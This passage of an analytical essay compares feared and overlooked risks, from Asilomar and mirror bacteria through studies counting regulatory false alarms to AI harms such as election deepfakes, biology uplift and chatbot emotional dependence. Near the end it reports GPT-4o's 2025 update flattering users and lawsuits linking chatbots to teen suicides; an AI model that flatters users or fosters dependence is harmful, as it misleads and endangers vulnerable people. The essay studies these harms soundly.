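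The precautions also had benefits that didn't depend on the danger being real. Many of the biochemists entering the field had no training in handling microbes, and microbiologists were horrified to see them pour live cultures down the sink. The guidelines forced them to learn safer habits, which also helped protect them from natural diseases.

James Watson, who shared a Nobel Prize for discovering the structure of DNA, signed the 1974 letter but soon regretted it. He later said of the delay, "for a couple of years I just thought about regulations, not about science." Boyer called the conference a nightmare. Stanley Cohen, who had developed the new method with him, thought the atmosphere was like a witch hunt and that people were afraid to say what they believed. Cohen, Watson and a few others voted against the organisers' statement.

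At least one scientist had explained in advance why the danger was probably small, which gives the critics a better argument than hindsight. In September 1974 the Harvard bacteriologist Bernard Davis wrote to Berg that bacteria in the gut must already be picking up foreign DNA. If the resulting combinations had any advantage, he argued, they would be common by now. Later research confirmed that microbes often take up foreign DNA in nature.

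Davis's argument was good but incomplete. Laboratories could produce combinations that had rarely or never occurred in nature, and grow them in huge numbers. Scientists could also choose genes for their effects, as they would to make a toxin. Grace found no strong evidence that the world had been close to disaster, and no argument for safety that everyone should have accepted in 1975. Her conclusion that the size of the original risk remains unclear seems fair.

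Whether this was too cautious depends partly on how much harm the delay did, and nobody seems to have measured that. The general moratorium lasted only about seven months, though some experiments waited years. Delaying a useful drug can lead to deaths, but the first medical product, human insulin, replaced animal insulin that most diabetics could already use. The harm was probably modest for a precaution against an epidemic, and it would have been much larger if NIH had kept the 1976 rules for decades.

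It is also unclear whether the precautions would have worked against a real danger. Grace imagines a harmful organism that escapes about once a month, and safety rules that halve the chance of an escape. If the organism causes stomach aches, the rules halve the number of stomach aches, but if its first escape destroys civilisation, they only delay the end by about a month. Containment has to be almost perfect to prevent irreversible harm, and the people at Asilomar had little idea how close to perfect theirs was.

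### What the conference left out

David Baltimore, one of the organisers, opened the meeting by ruling out discussion of biological weapons and of using the technique to engineer human beings. He thought the second topic would bring in values and politics and distract from the biology.

One of the conference's working groups disagreed about weapons, writing that military uses were perhaps the greatest danger of all and urging governments to ban them by treaty. After the Soviet Union collapsed, it emerged that its scientists had used recombinant DNA to develop biological weapons. Grace points out that worry about engineered weapons may also have distracted from natural diseases, which Baltimore still considers more promising as weapons.

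Krimsky complained that the participants had mostly assessed the experiments they wanted to do, and had ignored companies and anyone who might misuse the technique. Few experts in public health or ecology took part. The people assessing the experiments also had an interest in the result. Berg, Watson and Maxine Singer noticed that scientists tended to consider other people's experiments dangerous and their own safe. Pollack admitted that he would probably have explained away his concerns if they had threatened his work.

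Berg replied that the other issues were still far off, and that the organisers expected people to deal with them once they became "imminent and estimable". Both he and Baltimore think the conference succeeded because it stuck to scientific questions, and Berg doubts that a similar meeting could settle disputes about embryo research or modified crops, where people disagree about values. He is probably right that a broader agenda would have made agreement harder. But his rule gives priority to salient harms. A diffuse harm may already be widespread by the time anyone can estimate it, and a harm disputed on moral grounds may never become estimable.

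Some of these subjects also became relevant sooner than the organisers expected. Boyer helped found the biotechnology company Genentech in 1976, and human insulin made by bacteria entered clinical trials in 1980.

In February 2025, about 300 people met at Asilomar for a fiftieth-anniversary meeting called the Spirit of Asilomar. The organisers put biological weapons on the agenda, along with artificial intelligence, synthetic cells and organisms designed for release outside the laboratory, and invited people from well beyond biology. A separate group discussed who should decide what biotechnology is for. Participants produced a collection of separate appeals, which they called entreaties, instead of one set of rules. The meeting answered much of Krimsky's criticism, but a list of appeals is harder to enforce than guidelines attached to research funding.

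### Mirror-image bacteria

One subject of the anniversary meeting was a danger much like the one Berg's committee faced. Many biological molecules can exist in two forms that are mirror images of each other, like left and right hands. All known life builds its proteins from left-handed amino acids and has right-handed sugars in its DNA. A *mirror bacterium* would use the opposite forms. None exists, but chemists can already make some mirror proteins and stretches of mirror DNA.

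In December 2024, 38 scientists published a warning in the journal Science, with a technical report of about 300 pages. Their argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Immune systems recognise and destroy microbes with molecules that fit the microbes' own, as a glove fits a hand. Many of these molecules would not fit a mirror bacterium.
2. Viruses that kill bacteria, and many of the organisms that eat them, would have the same difficulty, so little would limit its numbers outdoors.
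3. It could feed on nutrients that have no left- or right-handed form, or make its own food from sunlight and carbon dioxide.
4. It might therefore cause fatal infections in people, animals and plants, and spread through the environment with no way of removing it.

They thought building one would take at least a decade and a great deal of money. They recommended that nobody try unless strong evidence showed it would be safe, and that funders refuse to pay for such work. They did not want to stop research on individual mirror molecules, which may make good drugs because the body breaks them down slowly.

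Some of the authors had been interested in making mirror life. Kate Adamala of the University of Minnesota had been working towards a mirror cell but stopped after studying the risks. Like Berg, she had something to lose by giving the warning, which makes it more credible.

Scientists discussed the warning at further meetings in Paris and Manchester during 2025. They widely agreed that nobody should create a mirror organism, but disagreed about where research should stop. A working mirror ribosome, the machine that cells use to build proteins, would be very useful for making drugs, but it would also be a major step towards a mirror cell. Ting Zhu of Westlake University in China, who works on mirror molecules, objected to broad restrictions on such research. UNESCO's bioethics committee recommended a precautionary moratorium on creating mirror cells. In January 2026, the Bulletin of the Atomic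 Scientists said in its Doomsday Clock statement that the international community still had no plan to deal with the risk.

A moratorium on building mirror bacteria should be easier to maintain than the one in 1974. Most molecular biologists wanted to use recombinant DNA immediately, but few laboratories have a reason to build a whole mirror bacterium, and chemists can make useful mirror molecules without one. The moratorium may become harder to maintain if research on mirror ribosomes and synthetic cells makes the final step cheap.

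The Asilomar method of starting with strict rules and relaxing them as evidence accumulates would be hard to apply to mirror bacteria. NIH was able to test Pollack's fear by putting virus DNA into bacteria and feeding them to mice. The equivalent test for mirror life would require somebody to make the organism, and a single escape might be catastrophic. Researchers can study how immune systems respond to mirror proteins, but this would answer only part of the question. If everyone continues to refrain from making mirror bacteria, nobody will find out whether the warning prevented a catastrophe or was a false alarm.

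Experts can evidently persuade people to act against a harm nobody has seen, if they can describe how it would happen. Asilomar isn't evidence that this prevents disasters, since the danger there was probably very small. In both cases, the people who understood the danger were also the ones whose experiments would have caused it, so they could reduce it by stopping those experiments. The working group that warned about weapons in 1975 also described that danger clearly, but its members had no influence over Soviet laboratories.

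## How often societies over-react and how often they miss a harm

The five technologies include false alarms, averted harms and missed harms, so anyone can pick cases to show that societies worry too much or too little. Some researchers have tried to count cases instead. A good count needs a list of cases chosen without regard to how they turned out and a rule for deciding which alarms were false, but none of the main attempts has had both.

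### Eighty-eight alleged false alarms

The *precautionary principle* is the idea that regulators should act against a suspected serious harm before anyone has proved it. Critics argue that it leads governments to regulate dangers that are trivial or don't exist. Hansen, Krayer von Krauss and Tickner (2007), in *Categorizing Mistaken False Positives in Regulation of Human and Environmental Health*, tested this claim on the critics' examples. They searched the literature, interviewed experts on regulation, and collected 88 environmental and health cases that somebody had called over-reactions.

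They accepted a case as a false alarm only if it met two conditions:

- Regulators suspected a risk and took action to reduce it, such as a ban, a restriction or a compulsory label. Paying for more research didn't count.
- Later evidence gave at least "high confidence" that the activity did not pose the suspected risk. On the scale they borrowed from climate science, this means a confidence of at least 67%.

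An updated account by Hansen and Tickner, in *The precautionary principle and false alarms* (2013), lists all 88 cases and the category they put each one in:

| Category | Cases | Example | Why they chose this category |
|---|---|---|---|
| Real risk | 28 | Acid rain | There was a hazard, and people or nature were exposed to it |
| "The jury is still out" | 32 | Mobile phones | Scientists were uncertain or disagreed |
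| Unregulated alarm | 11 | The MMR vaccine and autism | No regulator acted |
| Too narrow a definition of risk | 7 | Nuclear power | Critics had considered only some of the dangers |
| Risk-risk trade-off | 6 | Nitrites in cured meat | Removing one danger could create another |
| False alarm | 4 | Saccharin | Both conditions held |

About a third of the alleged false alarms were real risks, another third were undecided, and fewer than one in twenty were false alarms by this definition.

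One of the four was the American response to swine flu. In January 1976, twelve soldiers at Fort Dix, New Jersey, fell ill, and one of them died. Their virus was similar to the one that had killed 40 to 50 million people in 1918 and 1919. President Ford asked Congress for $135 million to vaccinate the whole country. A member of the advisory committee suggested making the vaccine and storing it until the virus spread, but according to the minutes the committee never really discussed the idea.

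The epidemic never came, but about 40 million people had been vaccinated by the time officials suspended the programme that December. Between one in 200,000 and one in 100,000 of them had developed Guillain-Barré syndrome, a rare nerve disease. That implies 200 to 400 cases, several times the normal number for that many people.

The other three were less dramatic:

- **Saccharin.** In 1977 the United States required warning labels on this sweetener because it caused bladder cancer in rats. Most scientists now think it doesn't have this effect in humans.
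- **Food irradiation.** American regulators withdrew permission to irradiate bacon in 1968 and were slow to approve other uses of radiation to kill germs in food. Later reviews found irradiated food safe to eat. Hansen and Tickner did not find similar evidence that the process is safe for workers, so they call this a false alarm only for consumers.
- **Southern corn leaf blight.** In 1971 the US Department of Agriculture decided that the country should plant extra maize in case this disease destroyed much of the harvest. The blight returned but did far less damage than the year before, probably because of the weather.

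Two of these four dangers were natural diseases, which have little to do with new technology. It is also unclear that either response was a mistake when officials chose it. The 1968 flu pandemic had cost the United States about $3.9 billion. If the vaccine would have prevented half of a similar loss, spending $135 million on it made financial sense as long as the chance of a pandemic was above about 7%. An official could have correctly put the chance at 20%, and the vaccine would still probably have been unnecessary.

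### How the total depends on the definition

In a reply published the same year, *Regulatory False Positives*, the risk analyst Louis Anthony Cox (2007) welcomes the attempt to count but rejects the researchers' method, objecting that they labelled many highly uncertain risks as real. For example, he says they mistook cautious assumptions, which regulators use as upper limits, for true values, and statistical associations for proven causes. They also treated assumptions about how much contaminated soil children swallow as evidence that dioxin in soil was harming them. Cox argues that such criteria can classify even a non-existent risk as real, which might be why the researchers found so few false alarms.

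Hansen and Tickner counted a case as a real risk even when the harm was limited, as with acid rain. Critics had written that acid rain posed little or no threat to American forests, crops, lakes or human health. In 1996, a US government research programme reported that most forests did not seem to be suffering, but that acid rain had damaged some sensitive ones, especially spruce and fir at high altitude. The risk was real, but the finding also partly supports the critics, who were mostly right about forests.

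Cox's objection affects the 28 real risks more than the four false alarms. If he is right that the evidence for many of the 28 was weak, most of them belong with the undecided cases rather than with the false alarms, because weak evidence of harm doesn't show that something is safe. Hansen and Tickner accept that other researchers might sort the cases somewhat differently but remain confident that false alarms are rare.

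The definition matters much more than any single judgement. These totals all come from the same 88 cases:

| What counts as a false alarm | Total | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Regulators acted, and there is now high confidence that the risk was absent | 4 | 5% |
| The same, plus alarms that no regulator acted on | 15 | 17% |
| The same, plus cases where the jury is still out | 47 | 53% |
| Everything except the cases classed as real risks | 60 | 68% |

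The second definition is closer to what most people mean by a false alarm. In 1998 a study of 12 children suggested that the MMR vaccine, which protects against measles, mumps and rubella, might cause autism. Large studies found no link, but by then many British parents had refused the vaccine. Few recent scares have been so clearly wrong, yet this one doesn't count under the strict definition because health agencies kept recommending the vaccine. But an alarm can be justified even if no regulator acts on it. The 11 unregulated alarms include the Dalkon Shield, a contraceptive device that injured many women.

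The third definition counts every unresolved danger as harmless, which is unlikely to be right, while the strict one leaves them all out. Among the resolved cases, four were false alarms and 28 were real risks, so the share of false alarms is about 13%.

All four definitions leave out over-prevention. Critics often complain that governments spend too much on small risks, but a small risk that regulators spent billions on would still count as real. Love Canal, for example, is on the list of real risks, although Kuran and Sunstein complained that the reaction was out of proportion to the danger. Nuclear power is not counted as a false alarm, partly because reactors produce waste and expensive electricity. We can't tell from either fact whether closing reactors prevented more deaths than it caused.

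The 5% is the share of accusations that the researchers upheld, not the share of regulations that were unnecessary. Most of the accusations came from a few works, several of them by well-known critics of regulation. If the critics looked for the clearest examples of over-reaction, the rate among ordinary regulations should be lower still. But they may have picked famous disputes, and a needless rule that nobody argued about would not have reached the list. The list also omits the year 2000 computer problem, which was outside the scope of the search, and the early rules on recombinant DNA, which might well have qualified.

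Hansen and Tickner offer an explanation for the large number of mistaken accusations. Some companies recruit scientists and media experts in advance to deny that their products are dangerous, whether or not they are. This happened with leaded petrol. Such denials would explain why some real risks appear on a list of false alarms, but they don't show which of the 32 unresolved cases are real risks.

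### Collections of missed harms

The European Environment Agency's *Late lessons from early warnings* (2013) is the second of two large collections of case studies. The first, from 2001, contained 14 cases, all missed harms. Its editors had wondered whether they were overlooking false alarms and invited industry representatives to suggest some, but received no suitable examples. The second collection added the study of the 88 cases, followed by nine chapters on missed harms, including leaded petrol, tobacco smoke and mercury poisoning at Minamata in Japan.

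The editors, with the help of advisers, chose the topics mainly because something had gone wrong. The collection therefore can't show how often societies miss harms or how seriously to take an early warning. Suppose scientists gave early warnings in all 14 of the original cases. If they gave only 28 such warnings in total over the same period, half were correct and governments should clearly have listened. If they gave 1,400, only 1% were correct, and a government that acted on every one would have spent most of its effort on false alarms.

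For the same reason, Hansen and Tickner go too far when they conclude that false alarms are "few and far between" compared with missed harms. They checked every alleged false alarm against a strict definition, but nobody checked a similar list of alleged missed harms. The second collection treats bisphenol A, a chemical used in plastics, as a missed harm, but in the same volume Hansen and Tickner mention it as a current dispute in which some scientists think regulators are doing too much. Under an equally strict definition of a missed harm, bisphenol A might also have been classed as unresolved.

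The collections are more useful for showing how societies miss harms. The editors found that the nine later cases had three things in common: there was enough evidence to act much earlier, companies were slow to respond and sometimes obstructive, and independent research was valuable. The lessons they drew from the first collection include paying for long-term monitoring and looking for blind spots in scientific knowledge. Independent research and monitoring would have helped with leaded petrol and did help with CFCs. But to know how much these measures usually help, we would need to study harms that people caught in time as well as those they missed.

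### One hundred risks drawn at random

Choosing cases at random is fairer. *Precautionary Regulation in Europe and the United States* (Hammitt, Wiener and colleagues, 2005) did this to test the popular belief that Europeans are more cautious about risk than Americans. Earlier comparisons had relied on a few prominent disputes, such as the one over genetically modified food.

The researchers gathered every list of risks they could find in English-language studies published since 1970. They removed entries that no government could regulate, such as a friend not appreciating a gift, and merged duplicates. This left 2,878 risks, from which they drew 100 at random. For each year from 1970 to 2004, they gave each risk a score of +1 if Europe had the stricter rules, −1 if the United States did, and 0 if the rules were equally strict or the researchers couldn't tell which were stricter. Two people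 scored the risks independently and then resolved their disagreements.

The average was very close to zero, with no statistically significant difference between the two. The individual risks followed several patterns:

| Pattern from 1970 to 2004 | Risks |
|---|---|
| Equally strict throughout | 33 |
| Europe always stricter | 11 |
| United States always stricter | 9 |
| Europe became relatively stricter | 21 |
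| United States became relatively stricter | 14 |
| Other, including repeated reversals | 12 |

The first row includes 12 risks for which the researchers found no information about regulation. Europe seems to have become slightly more cautious than the United States after about 1990, but by 2004 the average difference was less than 0.1 on a scale from −1 to +1, which is smaller than the famous disputes had suggested.

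This study doesn't show whether Europe or the United States was too cautious. Their rules could be equally strict while both over-react, or while both miss the same harm. The scores also reflect rules on paper, not how well officials enforced them, and give a trivial risk the same weight as a deadly one. The sample also couldn't include a harm that no researcher had listed.

Still, someone could use the same method to count false alarms and missed harms. They would draw risks at random from old lists, then record what governments did about each risk and how much harm the risk caused. The main difficulty would be estimating what would have happened without the response, as with any averted harm. A sample of 100 would also give only a rough answer. If five were false alarms, the true share could easily be anywhere from 2% to 11%.

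### An agency ranks its own problems

One of the lists that Hammitt and colleagues started from came from *Unfinished Business* (1987), a report by the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA). In 1986 the head of the EPA asked about 75 of its managers and experts to compare the risks from 31 environmental problems. Four groups of them ranked the problems by their risk of cancer, other illness, damage to nature, and damage to things people value, such as buildings and clear views.

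The experts' rankings differed greatly from the agency's priorities. Richard Morgenstern, who ran the agency's policy analysis office, listed the mismatches in a conference paper that year, *Priority-Setting at the Environmental Protection Agency, and Comparative Analysis of Environmental Problems* (1987). He named eight areas where the risk was relatively high but the agency was doing little, including indoor air pollution, pesticides, global warming and damage to the ozone layer. He also named four where the agency was doing a lot about a medium or low risk, all involving waste or underground storage tanks. Overall, the agency's priorities were closer to public opinion than to the experts' rankings.

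The clearest contrast was between hazardous waste and radon, a radioactive gas that seeps from rock and soil into houses and causes lung cancer. The table shows the cancer group's estimates. The levels of public concern come mainly from Roper opinion polls taken between 1984 and 1986.

| Problem | Cancer ranking | Estimated cancers a year | Public concern | EPA effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Indoor radon | Joint 1st | 5,000–20,000 | Low | Low |
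| Pesticide residues on food | 3rd | About 6,000 | Medium | Low |
| Other indoor air pollution | Joint 4th | 3,500–6,500 | Low | Low |
| Abandoned hazardous waste sites | 8th | Just over 1,000 | High | High |
| Active hazardous waste sites | 13th | Probably under 100 | High | High |

The early polls had no separate question about radon. Bostrom (1994), in *Risk Perception, Communication, and Management*, reports that radon ranked at or near the bottom of 25 environmental problems in Roper polls, and hazardous waste sites ranked at the top.

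The estimates were rough. The experts extrapolated from 35 abandoned waste sites to about 25,000, and from seven pesticides to 200. They ranked workplace chemicals equal first with radon, although they could attribute only about 250 cancers a year to these chemicals because they had studied just four of more than 20,000 substances. Morgenstern describes the exercise as expert opinion rather than objective analysis. But even if abandoned waste sites caused about five times as many cancers as estimated, they would only reach the bottom of the range for radon.

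A more serious difficulty is that the experts ranked the risk that remained after existing precautions. A problem could rank low because the agency had already dealt with it, and cutting the budget for it would then bring the danger back. Morgenstern thinks water pollution from factories and cities ranked low for this reason. He doubts that waste did, because its risk seemed low even though the agency had not been working on it for long.

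Low effort by the EPA didn't always mean neglect, because other agencies were responsible for workplaces and consumer products, and the EPA had no clear legal power over indoor air. The experts also didn't consider the cost of reducing each risk. Morgenstern suspected that extra money would do more good in the neglected areas, because the first steps against a problem are usually the cheapest, but he admitted that nobody had done the analysis.

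A committee of outside scientists reviewed the work in the EPA Science Advisory Board's *Reducing Risk* (1990). According to Bostrom, its first recommendation was that the agency focus on where it could reduce risk the most. The EPA Journal (1991) describes how the head of the EPA used the report to start a national debate about whether science should set the agency's priorities. Congress had left the agency little freedom to follow such advice. The GAO, which audits the federal government, pointed out that a dozen or so laws, often with different standards, governed the agency's work and made it hard to move resources from one problem to another.

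### Fairness and consent

A dispute in New Jersey shows how differently people can treat similar dangers. Early in the twentieth century, builders used waste from a radium factory as landfill in several towns. In the 1980s the state dug up some of the contaminated soil, and in 1986 it planned to mix this with clean soil and leave the mixture in a quarry in the rural township of Vernon. Officials said the diluted soil would be harmless. Thousands of residents protested, some threatened to block the trucks, and the state gave up the plan. Meanwhile, many houses in northern New Jersey had high levels of natural radon, and officials struggled to persuade homeowners to test for it.

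The risk communication researcher Peter Sandman, who worked in New Jersey, divided perceived risk into *hazard*, meaning the expected harm, and *outrage*, meaning everything about a risk that makes people angry. He thought the residents were responding to the second, not to which source of radiation was more dangerous. Nobody puts radon under a house, and the owner can decide whether to do anything about it. The people of Vernon had not caused the contamination, would gain nothing from taking the soil, and had not agreed to it.

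The polls offer some support for this view. Frederick Allen, who took part in the EPA's ranking, reported in the EPA Journal (1987) that 76% of Americans called chemical waste disposal a most serious environmental problem, but only 16% thought toxic waste was close enough to their homes to threaten their own health. So most people who worried about waste did not think it was likely to hurt them. Allen concluded that the public and the experts were answering somewhat different questions, because the experts had deliberately ignored whether a risk was voluntary, familiar or fair.

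Bostrom goes further and argues that calling the public's view of risk irrational is fairly meaningless. Experts use several definitions of risk, such as the worst possible outcome or the average expected loss, and can rank the same dangers differently depending on which they use. There is no scientific way to decide which definition a society should care about. She adds that the choice affects who gets money and political power, so it isn't purely technical.

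These critics are right that a government can reasonably spend more to prevent a death that a company imposes on its neighbours than one that people could easily prevent themselves. But fairness explains the strong concern about waste better than it explains the lack of concern about radon. Some owners may have avoided the test because they worried about the price of their house, but many probably didn't know that an invisible natural gas could kill them, so they hadn't consented to the risk. Children, who don't choose where they live, were exposed too.

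So the 1987 ranking is good evidence that the agency's effort did not follow the number of deaths, but weaker evidence that it should have. It also suggests that a danger can be well known to experts and still receive little attention. Radon and abandoned waste sites are both among the 88 alleged false alarms, and Hansen and Tickner classed both as real risks. Their method could not show that radon was probably killing at least five times as many people as the waste sites while getting much less of the agency's attention.

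### What past panics can show

People often respond to a warning about a new technology by pointing out that critics once warned about novels, bicycles, comic books and video games, and civilisation survived. They conclude that the latest warning is probably wrong too.

People mostly use the word "panic" for alarms that turned out to be false. When an alarm turns out to be justified, as with asbestos, cigarettes or CFCs, they call it a warning. A list of panics therefore contains mostly false alarms by definition, and its length can't show how often alarms are false. To measure that, a list would need to include every alarm of a similar kind, whatever happened afterwards. The 88 cases come closer to this than most lists, since critics had called them all over-reactions before anyone checked. Of these, 28 turned out to be real risks.

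Survivorship also makes the record harder to interpret when the feared harm is human extinction. Suppose ten past technologies had each carried a 10% chance of killing everyone. Humanity would have had a 35% chance of surviving all ten, and the survivors would see ten alarms and no catastrophe, just as they would if all ten technologies had been harmless. Philosophers disagree about how much this weakens the evidence, because survival was also more likely if the technologies were safe. The problem is much smaller for disasters that leave plenty of people to record them, such as reactor accidents.

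A 2025 essay makes a different objection, that past alarmists were often right about the effects of a technology. One example is in Plato's *Phaedrus*, where Socrates tells a story about a king who predicts that writing will make people forgetful, because they will stop exercising their memories. People who can write things down probably do memorise less, but most think the exchange was worth it. In the 1920s many Americans were horrified that cars were killing so many pedestrians. Their alarm was justified, and road crashes now kill more than a million people a year worldwide. Societies reduced the danger per mile but accepted these deaths in return for being able to drive.

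When someone says that an old alarm was wrong, they may mean that the effect never happened or that it happened and people got used to it. Only the first is evidence that alarmists make bad predictions. But it is as easy to pick examples of alarmists who were right as of alarmists who were wrong. In the 1950s the psychiatrist Fredric Wertham persuaded many Americans that comic books were turning children into criminals. Decades later, a researcher who examined his files found that he had distorted his evidence.

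Even a complete record of false alarms would support only a modest conclusion. If one alarm in ten is real, there is still a 12% chance that twenty in a row will be false. The record would give a reasonable starting estimate if we knew nothing else about a new alarm, but we usually know more, such as how the harm would happen and whether anyone has measured it. Rowland and Molina's argument about CFCs deserved more weight than a general record of chemical scares because they had described each step of the reaction and other scientists could test it.

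Knowing how often alarms are false also isn't enough to decide whether to act on one. If one alarm in ten is real, a precaution that fully prevents the harm is worth taking whenever it costs less than a tenth of the damage. Nine times out of ten, the precaution will turn out to have been unnecessary. A government that followed this rule perfectly would build up a long record of apparent over-reactions, which critics could use to argue against the next precaution.

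## AI harms that were feared and AI harms that were overlooked

The earlier cases developed over decades, but AI's harms have been a major public issue for only a few years, so most conclusions about them are provisional. For four of these harms, we already have enough evidence to compare the forecasts with what happened. Many people feared election deepfakes and AI help with biological weapons, while few worried that users would become emotionally dependent on chatbots. Some researchers had predicted for decades that AI systems would act outside their limits, and others had dismissed the idea.

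### Election deepfakes

A *deepfake* is a realistic image, video or recording, made with AI, of something that never happened. In January 2024, with dozens of countries about to vote, the World Economic Forum's annual survey of experts ranked misinformation and disinformation as the most serious global risk of the next two years. That month, thousands of people in New Hampshire got a phone call in which a deepfake of President Biden's voice urged them not to vote in the state's primary. People mostly feared a salient harm, that a convincing deepfake would appear days before an election, too late for anyone to disprove it, and change the result.

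Governments and companies reacted quickly. Within three weeks of the New Hampshire call, the US Federal Communications Commission ruled that existing law restricted AI-generated voices in automated calls, and it later fined the consultant responsible $6 million. Twenty technology companies, including Google, Meta and OpenAI, pledged in February to detect and label deceptive election content. By November, about twenty US states had laws on election deepfakes.

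AI misinformation did not flood the major elections of 2024 as feared. Meta reported that AI content made up less than 1% of the misinformation its fact-checkers had rated around those elections. The computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan examined 78 political deepfakes from that year and found that half were not meant to deceive anyone. Kapoor and Narayanan thought people could have made most of the deceptive ones cheaply without AI.

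This could have been an averted harm or a false alarm. The laws probably don't explain much of it, since The Straits Times' *AI deepfakes blur reality in 2026 US midterm campaigns* (2026) described them as still largely untested two years later. The company pledges may have helped more, but nobody has measured by how much. A simpler explanation is that campaigns and propagandists already had plenty of false material. Daniel Trielli, a media researcher quoted in WLRN's *Midterm elections likely to see increased effects of misinformation, reduced security* (2025), thinks disinformation would matter much less if people weren't so ready to believe it. If he is right, better fakes would have added little in 2024.

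Forecasters repeated the warning before the November 2026 US midterms. WPSU's *Voters to face unprecedented levels of AI-generated misinformation in 2026* (2025) expected far more realistic fakes of political opponents. Biometric Update's *AI fakery is turning fear into a voter suppression tool* warned that fakes might scare people away from voting.

The volume of AI-generated political advertising did grow before the 2026 US midterms. The Standard's *How AI muddies the waters ahead of US midterm elections?* (2026) reports that the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political advertising, had identified 220 AI-generated advertisements worth more than $137 million by October. The total for the whole 2024 election cycle was $50,000. The project called the 2026 figure "almost certainly" too low, because AI is hard to detect. But the figure includes advertisements that used AI for only part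 of their content, so it overstates spending on deepfakes. Jewish Exponent's *When Seeing Isn't Believing*, a post-election editorial, adds that only about a quarter of the advertisements disclosed their use of AI.

The makers differed from the anonymous foreign agents many people had imagined. The Republican Party's Senate campaign committee, for example, published a video, with a small label saying it was AI-generated, in which a fake James Talarico, a Democratic candidate, read out social media posts the real Talarico had written years earlier. The Straits Times reports that Meta and X had replaced professional fact-checkers with notes written by users. Concluding from 2024 that the danger was imaginary would have left people poorly prepared for 2026.

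A count of advertisements can't show whether they changed any votes. In March, a Reuters review found that Republicans were using deepfakes more than Democrats. Democrats later won majorities of at least 259 to 173 in the House and 56 to 44 in the Senate, according to Lau, Frame and colleagues (2026), in *November 2026 US Tech Policy Roundup*. So deepfakes probably didn't decide who controls Congress, though they could have affected a close race. Testing the fear about turnout would require comparing similar places where voters saw different numbers of deepfakes.

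A more diffuse harm is that people may stop trusting genuine recordings. A Jewish Exponent editorial argues that a politician caught on video can now claim the video is fake. This harm doesn't depend on any particular deepfake succeeding, and no single election would reveal it. The editorial recommends disclosure rules, but these would do little to help, since a politician can deny a real recording whether or not fakes are labeled.

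### Help with biological weapons

The second fear is that a chatbot could coach someone with no scientific training through making a dangerous virus. The harm could be catastrophic and is easy to picture, and both AI companies and governments have treated it as one of the most important risks to study.

Companies acted before anyone had shown the danger was real. In May 2025, Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with extra protections because it could not rule out that the model would help novices make such weapons. OpenAI took similar precautions with a new agent in July. The protections include *safety classifiers*, separate programs that monitor conversations and block dangerous answers.

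That summer, Hong, Kleinman and colleagues tested how much the models could help without these classifiers, and reported the results in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (2026). They recruited 153 people with little or no laboratory experience, mostly undergraduates, and randomly assigned half to use the internet alone and half to also use the leading models from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI. Over eight weeks, participants worked without human guidance on laboratory tasks that resembled steps in making a virus from its genetic sequence. The three core tasks were growing human cells, assembling pieces of DNA and producing a harmless virus. The staff who judged the results did not know who had used AI.

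| | With AI | Internet only |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | 77 | 76 |
| Forecast share completing all three core tasks | 27% | 12% |
| Actual share completing all three | 5.2% | 6.6% |
| Share completing the cell-growing task | 68.8% | 55.3% |

The forecasts came from a survey of specialists and of forecasters with strong records. They implied that about 21 people in the AI group would complete the core tasks, but only four did, compared with five in the other group. The respondents overestimated both how much AI would help and how well novices would do without it.

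The trial is weak evidence that AI gave no help. So few people finished that even if AI had doubled the odds of success, the trial would have had only about a 36% chance of detecting it. When the researchers pooled all the tasks afterwards, they estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. The AI group was also ahead at 21 of the 22 stages the researchers tracked, although this didn't lead to more people finishing.

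Participants' impressions suggest that the models were less useful than they seemed to people who weren't using them. During the study, people using AI became less convinced that it was helping them, while people without it became more convinced that it would have helped. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Written instructions may be a poor way to teach a skill that people learn by watching and practising.

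The trial ran from June to August 2025, and newer models have since replaced those it tested. Hong and colleagues warn against using their result as a worst-case estimate, partly because of these newer models and partly because people are getting better at using AI. However, their participants had a fully equipped laboratory, which a real attacker would have to obtain. The trial provides little evidence about people with some training, who could ask better questions and notice wrong answers.

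Because the classifiers were off, the trial provides rare evidence of what might have happened without one of the main precautions. It suggests that the danger from novices using mid-2025 models was smaller than experts had thought. But this doesn't show that the precautions were a mistake. The companies didn't have this evidence when they adopted them, and blocking some legitimate questions is a fairly small drawback if it reduces even a slight chance of an epidemic.

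Asilomar's method of gradually relaxing strict rules is harder to apply to AI because the models being tested keep changing. Biologists could spend years studying the same laboratory strain of bacteria, but AI companies had already released newer models by the time the trial's results appeared in February 2026. Even if the fear was a false alarm in 2025, it could still be correct about a later model. The absence of an attack wouldn't show that the fear was unfounded either, since biological attacks are very rare anyway.

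### Emotional dependence and flattery

People warned about emotional attachment to chatbots long before chatbots worked well. In 1966 the computer scientist Joseph Weizenbaum described ELIZA, a simple program that imitated a therapist, mostly by turning users' statements into questions. He was disturbed by how readily people confided in it, and later wrote that brief contact with it could produce delusional thinking in normal people. DeepMind researchers also mentioned the danger of treating a chatbot as a person in their 2021 list of 21 risks from language models.

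These warnings attracted much less attention than warnings about disasters. In 2023, hundreds of researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that compared the risk of extinction from AI with pandemics and nuclear war. A lonely person talking to a chatbot every evening did not look like an emergency, and might have enjoyed the conversations.

In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, the model behind ChatGPT, and users noticed that it had begun praising almost anything they said. Researchers call this *sycophancy*, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear. OpenAI withdrew the update within days. It explained that it had given more weight to users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, which had probably favoured agreeable answers. Some testers had felt the model was slightly off, but the company's measurements looked good and it had no specific test for sycophancy.

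Lawsuits drew attention to more serious cases. In October 2024, a Florida mother sued Character.AI, a service that lets people talk to invented characters, after her 14-year-old son died by suicide. In August 2025, the parents of a 16-year-old sued OpenAI after his suicide. These families gave journalists and legislators names, dates and records of the conversations, which are usually missing for harms spread across many people. The lawsuits' claims don't prove that a chatbot caused either death, and individual cases can't show how common the problem is.

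In October 2025, OpenAI estimated that in a given week about 0.15% of ChatGPT users had conversations with explicit signs of possible suicidal planning or intent, and that 0.15% showed heightened emotional attachment to the chatbot. With roughly 800 million weekly users, each figure represents about 1.2 million people. The first figure does not measure the harm ChatGPT does, because many people in distress would have been so without a chatbot.

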